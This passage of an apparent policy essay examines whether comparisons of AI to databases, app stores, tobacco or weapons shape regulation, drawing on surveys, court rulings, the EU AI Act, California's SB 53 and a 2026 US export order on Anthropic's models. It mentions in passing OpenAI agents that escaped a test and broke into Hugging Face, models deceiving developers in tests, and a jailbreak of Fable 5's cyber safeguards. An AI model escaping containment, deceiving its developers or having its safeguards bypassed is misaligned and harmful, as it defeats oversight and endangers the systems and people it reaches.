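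An effect is also easier to find with crime, because everyone in the preliminary survey knew roughly what to do about a beast, whereas few people have an opinion about what governments should do about relational databases. If people interpret an analogy by carrying over connected relations, as structure-mapping theory holds, they first need to know what those relations are. App stores are more familiar, but the comparison can either sound hopeful or cast AI companies as gatekeepers. Simply telling readers that AI companies resemble app-store owners might make some less worried and others more worried, so that the average hardly changes.

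### How Americans describe AI

People come up with some comparisons themselves, without an executive or experimenter suggesting them. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans online, about a thousand in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked each person to complete "AI is like…" with the best metaphor for how AI works. To keep out chatbot-written answers, they disabled pasting and removed 276 responses that closely resembled ChatGPT's.

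This left 11,790 usable metaphors. Software grouped those with similar meanings, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand until they had 20. The table shows the seven most common.

| Comparison | Share of metaphors | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator | 10% | No clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | No clear trend |
| Search engine or database navigator | 9% | Fell |
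| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Library | 5% | Fell |

Some participants therefore made a comparison similar to the database one, though most people in that group probably had Google in mind. One participant came closer to Codd's relational database, describing a computer that attaches keywords to its data and retrieves whatever matches the word someone uses. None of the 20 groups is about app stores, perhaps because the question was about how AI works, not the companies that sell it. The answers describe the technology, as do most of the comparisons in Maas's review.

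People described AI in more human terms over the period. The share of metaphors that treated AI as a person rose by 34%. A score for warmth, based on how close each metaphor's wording was to words such as "friendly", rose by 41%, while a similar score for competence fell by 8%. People also compared AI to teachers and friends more often. These changes came before the agents of 2026, so people had begun to move away from the software comparisons before they saw AI break into anything.

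Cheng and colleagues then tested how well the metaphors predicted people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3%, and the scores for warmth, competence and human likeness another 6%. People who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it more. Those who called it a thief trusted it less, though there were only 57 of them.

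None of this shows that a metaphor creates trust, and Cheng and colleagues don't claim that it does. People who already like AI will probably choose a friendly comparison, in which case the warmth score partly measures that same attitude. Choices also varied by demographic group. Men, white participants and people under 38 were more likely to mention a search engine, and men also trusted AI more. If people who think of AI as a search engine were found to trust it more, a researcher would have to check whether this was only because more of them were men.

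The survey measured trust in AI and willingness to use it, which are different from views on regulation. A hospital manager may trust a database and still want a strict law on who can see patients' records.

### Preferences without a comparison

To know whether a comparison has changed what people want, researchers need to know what those people would have wanted without it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which proposal in each pair they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

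Because the features were combined at random, differences in people's choices show how much each feature mattered. The largest difference was 12 percentage points, between proposals that put safety first and those that put innovation first. If each option appeared equally often, people chose the safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and the innovation-first ones about 44%. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but by only about three points each. Support for regulation was broad, since even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the scale when people rated them separately.

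The survey asked about AI at work, in policing and in war. People put safety first by similar margins in all three. They preferred government control in policing and war, but had no clear preference between governments and companies for AI at work. What people believed AI was being used for seems to have affected whom they wanted in charge of it. A metaphor would probably affect that preference less than a plain statement that the system belongs to the army.

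Lundgren and Tallberg described AI the same way to everyone, in a balanced summary of its benefits and risks. People who considered AI risky had a stronger preference for safety, so a comparison that makes AI seem more dangerous might change policy preferences. But the survey only measured how risky people thought AI was and didn't try to change their views. The proposals also left out the choices that matter most in this dispute, such as whether to regulate models or uses and whether to impose duties on platform owners.

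None of the experiments described here compares AI to a database or an app store, so they can't show whether an executive who uses either comparison changes anyone's mind about regulation. The results on crime are too mixed to suggest an answer.

### Nine officials in North Carolina

The people who write the rules know more about AI than the average survey participant, and they discuss it for months. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Five took place before the council published its plan for AI in July 2026, and four took place afterwards. One of the 13 themes the researchers identified was "Reasoning by analogy", which covers comparisons with other technologies, institutions or areas of policy.

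They give no count of how often members reasoned this way, but they quote one who said that AI "reminds me a lot of the broadband conversation we had 10 years ago". That member also opposed spending money to train people on something that not everyone could get. Another pointed out that a fibre cable to someone's front porch is no help if that person can't afford the internet or a laptop. Broadband made these officials think about who gets left out, a concern that neither the database nor the app-store comparison raises.

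Members also compared North Carolina with other states. One recalled the council asking, "Who else has done this?" Many states had similar tools, and Oklahoma and Texas had also recommended inventories of the AI systems their agencies use. Comparing states is often more useful to officials than comparing products, because another state has similar agencies and may already have found out what goes wrong. But it can also spread a mistake if each state assumes another has tested the idea.

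At least one member reached the database camp's conclusion for a different reason. This member doubted that general rules could fit a technology as varied as AI, said that policy "has to be grounded in a specific use case", and expected most decisions to come from agencies that already regulate particular fields. Gaikwad and colleagues quote no comparison with databases in support of this view.

Much of the plan's form depended on legal authority, staffing and budgets, and had little to do with what AI resembles. The governor could order agencies to list their AI systems, but only the legislature could give residents a right to sue. Existing offices could handle the inventory, while a complaints process needed new staff. One member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Even an official completely convinced by a comparison with nuclear power would have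 faced the same limits.

Interviews record the reasons people give, which may differ from their actual reasons. Officials can prepare a respectable account in advance and may leave out influences such as a lobbyist's phone call. One council member said that feedback came more often from vendors than from constituents, so if comparisons influence officials, those that suit vendors may have an advantage. But interviews with nine people on one council can't show how common that is, and they weren't designed to trace where a comparison came from.

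### Counting comparisons in public debate

Researchers could instead look for influence in speeches and official documents by counting comparisons and seeing which policies appear alongside them. They would first have to agree on what counts as the same comparison. Stone complains that many researchers invent their own categories for each study, so one person's "conflict" is another's "war" or "battle" and nobody can compare the results.

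To build a shared list, he first took 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a metaphor database, split each into its two halves, and grouped those that drew on similar images. "Argument is war" went into the same group as metaphors about battlefields and invaded territory. He then checked the groups against 82 earlier studies of political language and arrived at 49 categories, which he calls narrative frames.

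A researcher asks what each frame emphasises and what it leaves out. Describing AI development as a race, for instance, emphasises speed and winning, and may draw attention away from what happens after someone wins. But it can also encourage people to follow rules, because most races have them.

The list has no category for databases, app stores or software platforms. A researcher might put a database under "machine" or "container", and an app store under "transaction" or "power and hierarchy". Two people could easily choose differently, and Stone leaves it to future research to test how often they would agree. To study this dispute, a researcher would do better to add categories for the software comparisons and separate the two versions of the app store.

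Figurative language can also be hard to recognise. Stone lists "Deploying AI Safety" as an example of the war frame, but engineers say "deploy" whenever they release software, and few of them are thinking of war. A simple word count would also miss whether a speaker accepts the comparison. Evans wrote of ChatGPT, "This is not a database," but a search for "database" would count his sentence as a use of the comparison.

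A careful count could show who uses each comparison and whether it spreads before or after a policy change, but not that the comparison caused the change, since a scandal or an election might have caused both.

### Which came first, the comparison or the policy

People may choose a comparison because it supports a policy they already want. Thibodeau and Boroditsky note that Ronald Reagan declared a "war on drugs" in the 1980s, that longer sentences followed, and that America's incarceration rate has since more than quadrupled. The metaphor may have made harsh sentences seem natural, but a government that already wanted them would also have found "war" a convenient word. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also mention a Chicago programme that treats crime like a contagious disease. An epidemiologist runs it, and his training could explain both the metaphor and the methods.

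The AI debate has similar cases. Mensch compared models to a programming language while opposing a rule that would have applied to his own company. Nadella stopped comparing models to databases in 2026 but still expected many models to exist, so his forecast apparently didn't depend on the comparison. Neither case shows that the speaker was insincere. People with a commercial interest in a conclusion often believe it, and they may notice the comparisons that support it first.

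If comparisons change people's policy preferences, correcting a bad comparison should change some minds. But if people choose comparisons to fit the policies they already prefer, someone who loses an argument about databases will probably compare AI to web browsers or calculators instead.

Suppose a survey found that 30% of people who think of AI as a database want governments to approve models before release, compared with 60% of everyone else. Suppose also that researchers randomly assigned people to read one of two descriptions of AI, and that 50% of those who read a neutral one wanted approval, compared with 46% of those who read one comparing AI to a database. Reading the comparison would have lowered support by four points, much less than the 30-point gap in the survey. Most of that gap would probably come from people's earlier opinions or other differences between the groups, although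 hearing a comparison for years could have more effect than reading it once.

An experiment to separate the two directions would need two halves. In the first, researchers would ask people about AI policy and, a few weeks later, randomly give each person one of four texts: a neutral description, the database comparison, the hopeful app-store comparison or the gatekeeper one. All four would contain the same facts about AI. People would then choose between rules for models, rules for uses and duties on platform owners, both immediately and a month later. Asking for their views beforehand, as Steen and colleagues did, would show whose views had changed and how. A sample of about 2,000 people, the size of each of Lundgren and Tallberg's national samples, would be enough to look for a fairly small effect.

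The second half would try to change people's view of a rule without telling them anything about AI. Everyone would read about a proposed law requiring approval before release, but half would be told that the agency decides within three weeks and the other half that it takes three years. The slow version would presumably be less popular. Everyone would then say what AI is most like. If people told about the slow agency were also more likely to choose a database, their opinion of the law would have influenced their choice of comparison, because the two versions differ only in how long the agency takes.

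Both halves of the experiment could show an effect, since a person might choose a comparison to defend a view and then become more certain of the view by repeating it. People who argue about AI for a living would need a separate test. Researchers could randomly assign lobbyists or policy students to write a speech for or against the law and record the comparisons they used. That would show how readily a paid advocate changes comparisons to suit a client. The speeches could still persuade an undecided audience, so the researchers would also need to present them to people with no view on the law and ask those people about it again afterwards.

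## Law and official decisions: what happened when comparisons became rules

An experimenter can give different comparisons to different readers, but can't run the same test on a government. To find out whether a comparison influenced an official decision, researchers have to rely on the papers, speeches and recollections that officials leave behind. One of the most careful attempts concerns the Vietnam War.

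### How Khong tested an analogy

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked why President Lyndon Johnson chose in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam gradually and send American ground troops to the South. Officials kept comparing Vietnam to earlier crises, including the Korean War and the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Sceptics thought the officials had already made up their minds and were using history to win over the public.

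Khong listed six ways an analogy can help someone make a decision. It can define the situation, indicate what is at stake and suggest a response. It can also help them judge each possible response's chance of success, morality and dangers. Khong checked which option an analogy supported and whether Johnson had chosen it. He then searched declassified papers and interviewed former officials to see whether they had used the analogy in private while still deciding.

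The first check matters because a vague analogy fits almost anything. The Munich analogy implies that someone must stop an aggressor, which is compatible with any kind of intervention. The Korean analogy is more specific. American troops had saved South Korea, but China entered the war in 1950 after those troops advanced towards its border. An official thinking of Korea would want to intervene while avoiding attacks that might provoke China, and Johnson did roughly that. He rejected both withdrawal and the much heavier bombing that some of his advisers wanted.

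The private papers help to answer sceptics who think officials used comparisons only in speeches. George Ball, a senior State Department official, thought Vietnam was more like the war France had lost there in 1954. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent Johnson a memo arguing that the French comparison was misleading, which suggests that comparisons mattered in private deliberations too. Even so, someone who feared China for other reasons could have recommended the same policy without thinking about Korea.

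Most private papers on AI policy are still secret, but outsiders can check whether a comparison came before a decision, and whether it is a better fit for the rule officials chose than for the rules they rejected.

### A bookshop, a newspaper and a collage

The influence of comparisons is easier to trace in court decisions, because judges have to publish their reasons. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York had to decide whether CompuServe, an early online service, was liable for defamatory statements in a newsletter it carried. The judge compared the service to a library, bookshop or newsstand. American law already protected booksellers who neither knew nor had reason to know what was in a book, and CompuServe won.

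Four years later a state court considered a case against CompuServe's competitor Prodigy, where an anonymous user had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, screened posts for offensive words and employed people to enforce its rules. The judge wrote that it was "expressly likening itself to a newspaper", and newspapers are legally responsible for what they print. He therefore treated Prodigy as a publisher, which could be liable for a post that none of its staff had read.

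The choice of comparison changed the result in these cases because each comparison carried its own rule of liability. The judges also had a factual reason to choose different comparisons, since Prodigy controlled more of what appeared on its service. Together, the rulings gave online services a reason to stop removing offensive posts. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of its users' posts, even if it removes some of them. The law did not settle whether an online service was more like a bookshop or a newspaper.

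A comparison similar to the database one has now appeared in copyright law, where it helps the people suing AI companies. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the models "sophisticated collage tools" that hold compressed copies of the training images, according to Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI. Critics replied that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. If a model stores the pictures, its developer may have copied them unlawfully, whereas taking measurements may be allowed. A developer that tells legislators its model is only a database might therefore weaken its own defense in a copyright case.

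Within about a week in November 2025, two European courts reached different answers on whether AI models store the works they were trained on. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training photographs. A court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of several German songs, because simple prompts could get the models to reproduce them almost word for word. The courts applied different laws to different models, and one model may have memorised more than the other, which a general comparison for "AI" can't determine.

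### The databank laws

Governments never regulated database software, and no American agency licensed database engines or approved new versions. But the records that organisations kept on computers worried people long before anyone could buy a relational database. In 1965 advisers to the American government proposed a national data centre that would combine files from several agencies, and Congress held hearings the next year on how it might affect privacy.

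In 1972 Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, set up a committee to study the problem. Its 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code of fair information practice. The first principle was "There must be no personal data record-keeping systems whose very existence is secret." Under the others, people would be able to see and correct their records and stop an organisation from using them for a new purpose without consent. Organisations would have to make sure that the data were reliable and guard against misuse.

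Congress put much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies. An agency must publish a notice describing each system of records it keeps about individuals and tell Congress in advance when it proposes a new one. The act has broad exemptions for intelligence and law enforcement and does not cover private companies, although Congress had already given people some rights over their credit reports in 1970. The committee's work came before the act and closely matches it, but Congress passed the act a few months after Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate, when many Americans had a new reason to fear what the government might do with secret files.

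A defender of the database comparison can point out that the act regulates how agencies keep and use records, whatever software they have. This fits the case for regulating the uses of AI instead of the models. But the duty to give notice applies before an agency has misused anything, and even if the public never sees the system. Someone could use this history to argue that AI developers should disclose in advance the powerful models they use internally. Chollet and Wylie were not arguing for such a requirement when they said that databases went unregulated.

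### App stores in court

App stores have faced much more direct regulation. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, passed in 2022, imposes duties on large gatekeepers, and the European Commission named Apple as one in September 2023. Apple must let other companies' app stores onto the iPhone, let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and rank its own products fairly. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers. Apple asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Much of the dispute is still about what Apple may charge, as shown by the separate rates for linked purchases in the terms it introduced in October 2026.

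As passed, the act lists the kinds of service it covers, including app stores, search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants, but not AI models. An official who wanted to apply it to ChatGPT would have to argue that it is one of the listed services, so the choice of comparison would have legal consequences. If ChatGPT counted as a search engine, for example, the rule on ranking would matter most.

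In the United States, Epic Games sued both Apple and Google in 2020 and got different results. A judge rejected Epic's claim that Apple was an illegal monopolist, but ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. In 2023 a jury found that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps. Google's phones were in some ways more open than Apple's, but the jury had heard about Google's deals with phone makers and developers to discourage rival stores. The two app stores charged similar commissions, yet the cases ended differently, so calling something an app store doesn't show which competition rule it has broken. A later dispute over Apple's 27% commission on linked purchases went to the Supreme Court in 2026.

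States have also passed laws requiring app stores to check their users' ages. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and as passed it let parents sue from 31 December 2026. California's version, signed that October, was due to apply from the start of 2027. Texas's law was due to take effect in January 2026, but a federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked it in December 2025, writing that it was like a law that would "require every bookstore to verify the age of every customer at the door". Texas appealed.

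Pitman's comparison made the law sound absurd, but it also mattered legally. The American constitution protects selling books as speech, so a state needs a very strong reason to restrict readers' access to a bookshop. Selling beer has no such protection, and an official who compared an app store to an off-licence would consider age checks routine. Each comparison fits some apps, because an app store carries newspapers as well as gambling games.

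Even if AI were exactly like a database or an app store, governments could still have reason to regulate it. Databases provide precedents for duties to disclose and correct information, and app stores provide precedents for rules on access, fair ranking and age checks. Whether any of these rules should apply to AI depends on whether the reason for the rule also applies. Concern about misuse of personal data does, because an AI company that holds such data can misuse it as easily as a government agency can. The reason for making Apple admit rival stores applies poorly to a model that customers can replace in an afternoon.

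### California's cigarettes and seat belts

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier AI safety in September 2024 and asked three scholars to prepare advice for the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses historical comparisons unusually openly. Its three main cases are the early internet, tobacco and the energy industry, rather than databases or app stores.

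The tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed that the science was uncertain. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line and fought a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. In the energy case, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute said carbon dioxide levels could realistically rise by 25% by 2000. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company described such projections as speculative.

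The comparison with tobacco is useful, though cigarettes have little in common with language models, because in both industries the company knows more about its product's dangers than anyone else and loses money if others find out. The remedy is to make companies disclose what they know and let outsiders check it, which reduces this advantage. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that AI companies have the same advantage, since Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most useful. Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives, and they note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic later published embarrassing details of their models' break-ins.

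Researchers had warned about weak internet security in the 1970s, but governments mostly responded to one incident at a time, and the weaknesses were hard to remove once commercial networks depended on them. After a worm spread across the internet in 1988, prosecutors charged its author under a general computer fraud law. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disputes over a technology without its own rules still end up in court, where judges apply existing law.

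Bommasani and colleagues also give three short examples of regulation that worked: pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Carmakers opposed a seat-belt requirement, but the belts didn't stop cars from taking people where they wanted to go. They acknowledge that a driver can reduce his own risk by wearing a belt, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. Unlike seat belts, some AI safeguards also make the product less useful. For example, a model that refuses to discuss software flaws is less helpful to the people who repair them.

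The choice of cases weakens the argument more than any of these differences do. Governments acted too late in three of the cases and acted well in the other three. None shows a government imposing an expensive rule against a danger that never appeared. Bommasani and colleagues looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Such cases are a reasonable guide to how to intervene, but we can learn little from them about how often early intervention is a mistake.

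The report came out early enough to have influenced the law. Its final version appeared in June 2025, legislators expanded a bill called SB 53 the following month, and Newsom signed it in September. The law's opening findings mention the working group, and it requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the tobacco case that disclosure is insufficient without independent verification. The comparison may therefore help explain why California wanted transparency, but not why legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill.

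A less prominent comparison, to biosecurity, fits one of SB 53's provisions better. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that biosecurity rules cover research inside a laboratory whether or not anything is released. SB 53 likewise requires developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Tests in which models deceived their developers were also part of the argument for this requirement, so biosecurity may have been more an example than a reason.

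### The EU's products and models

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it adapted the system that already covered products such as toys and lifts. Under that system, a company checks that its product meets the requirements, attaches a CE mark and places it on the market. The proposal's strictest requirements applied to particular uses of AI, including hiring and credit scoring. The comparison between AI and products came before the decision and shaped it in detail, so it is a stronger case of influence than any politician's slogan.

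It accounts for only part of the act. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added duties for suppliers of general-purpose models that apply however customers use the models. Suppliers must document the model and publish a summary of its training content, with some exceptions for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the supplier must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Mensch compared models to the C programming language during the negotiations over these duties, but the final law still covered models.

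The EU regulates both AI models and their uses, although the debate often presents these as alternatives. If a firm uses another company's model to build a tool for screening job applicants, the model's developer has duties for the model, the firm has duties for the tool, and the employer who uses the tool has some too.

Maas warned that treating AI as a product leaves out risks that arise during development, and the act has this gap. It excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a system on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. The drafters of the exception were thinking of trials that a company plans, and OpenAI's agents got out by themselves, though a lawyer could argue that a test becomes "real-world" once the agents reach the internet.

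### Is a prompt an export?

The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 depended on a comparison that few people outside export law would recognise as one. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in writing that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with added safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

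Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in America as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export." The rule makes sense for a blueprint, because someone who has seen one can take the knowledge home. The order was based on the assumption that the same is true of someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that assumption doubtful. A user never sees the model's parameters or source code, and the Commerce Department has classed cloud computing, which also lets people use a distant machine, as a service outside these rules. The department will probably reply that distillation lets a rival train a copy from the model's answers. But an engineer can sometimes, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules still don't count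 giving a foreigner in America the running version as a deemed export. If that possibility doesn't make sharing ordinary software a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make giving access to a model one.

The comparison with ordinary software therefore favoured Anthropic here. It was a good comparison on the narrow point of what a user receives, which is decisive under the export rules. Whether the model could act on its own didn't matter to that question, although it might matter a great deal to whether Congress should write a new rule.

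In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked Commerce on 18 June to confirm its legal authority and say whether it had followed the public notice process that the statute requires before the government controls an emerging technology. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which ended the dispute without the government having to win the argument about exports.

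### A weapon or a faulty product

Officials did use a more vivid comparison, likening Mythos to a weapon. In April 2026, eight weeks before the order, an unnamed American official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The official was talking about Anthropic's lobbying and didn't propose export controls. On 13 June, the day after the order, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, made the comparison publicly in a post reproduced in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic itself had "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon".

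Anthropic preferred to describe the episode as a product recall. Its statement, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, denied that a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a limited way around the safeguards) should be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic also argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks replied that a flaw that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious.

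Khong's first check helps compare the two. The rule let Americans keep using the models but kept foreigners out, which fits the weapon comparison because governments often let their own citizens have things they won't export. A recall would normally remove a dangerous product from everyone. But the way the order ended looks more like a recall. Anthropic says it worked with the government to train a better filter for the behaviour in question. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, although nobody had made the underlying model less capable of finding software flaws.

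Lutnick gave a reason from export law, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Diversion means a product reaches someone the government wants to keep it from. Four days earlier, he had let named organisations use Mythos 5 after finding that suitable safeguards were in place and noting Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for the models (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

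The order also conflicted with the administration's own policy. Earlier in June, the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, and critics called the controls a licensing system by another name, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, saw a lesson in the episode about relying too heavily on certain models. His concern resembles developers' concern about Apple, except that the American government was the gatekeeper that cut off Canadian users.

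### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois now requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year, which California does not. Auditors visit on a schedule and report on whether the company has followed its own safety procedures. This differs from requiring approval before release or keeping examiners on site permanently, as bank regulators do. An auditor who visits once a year could easily have missed the two-day attack on Hugging Face, but might have found that OpenAI staff had set aside earlier warnings.

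The tobacco and energy cases in the California report point more directly to this rule than to California's own law. The dates give less support to the idea that those cases led to the rule, because Bommasani and colleagues mention that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering annual audits when they wrote. Outside accountants have also long checked companies' books. Legislators in Illinois could have borrowed the idea from finance, from AI researchers or from another state's bill without comparing AI to anything, so the rule's resemblance to older ones doesn't show that they had those rules in mind.

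### Too many explanations

The June order shows how hard it is to identify the reason for a recent decision. On the day of the order, an administration official told Axios that Commerce acted because another company claimed to have got past the safeguards on Mythos (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, though Anthropic said nobody had raised this in their talks (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026)). Another senior official blamed Anthropic's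 "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*).

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave Congress a more orderly account of how the order came about. Members asked him about a report that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that there had been no review by other departments and none was required.

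These accounts could all be partly true. A warning from Amazon might have led officials to evaluate the model, and an existing quarrel with Anthropic might have made them less patient about the result, although Sacks denied that the quarrel played any part. But most of the speakers were explaining a decision already under criticism, so they had reason to choose the explanation that sounded best. Khong could compare what Johnson's advisers said in public with what they had written to one another, but for the June order outsiders have only a leaked letter, anonymous remarks and a budget hearing.

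A similar case can sometimes show whether a comparison was necessary for a decision. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. If officials sought much the same restriction on a model that nobody had promoted as a cyberweapon, the label may have mattered less than what the models could do. But this was a request rather than an order. The second decision was also partly a result of the first, because every AI company knew by then what might happen if it refused, so the two aren't independent evidence.

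Other decisions provide few cases of this kind. Only a handful of governments have written rules for frontier models, and their officials read one another's drafts, hear from the same companies and often consult the same experts. Even if every government that compared AI to tobacco had passed a transparency law, the comparison might not have been the reason, because one government might have acted first and the rest copied both its law and its comparison. To find out, a researcher would need dated drafts and internal memos showing which options officials considered and why they rejected some of them. Such records can stay private for years, as American officials' papers on Vietnam did, and Commerce sent its June letter to Anthropic in confidence.
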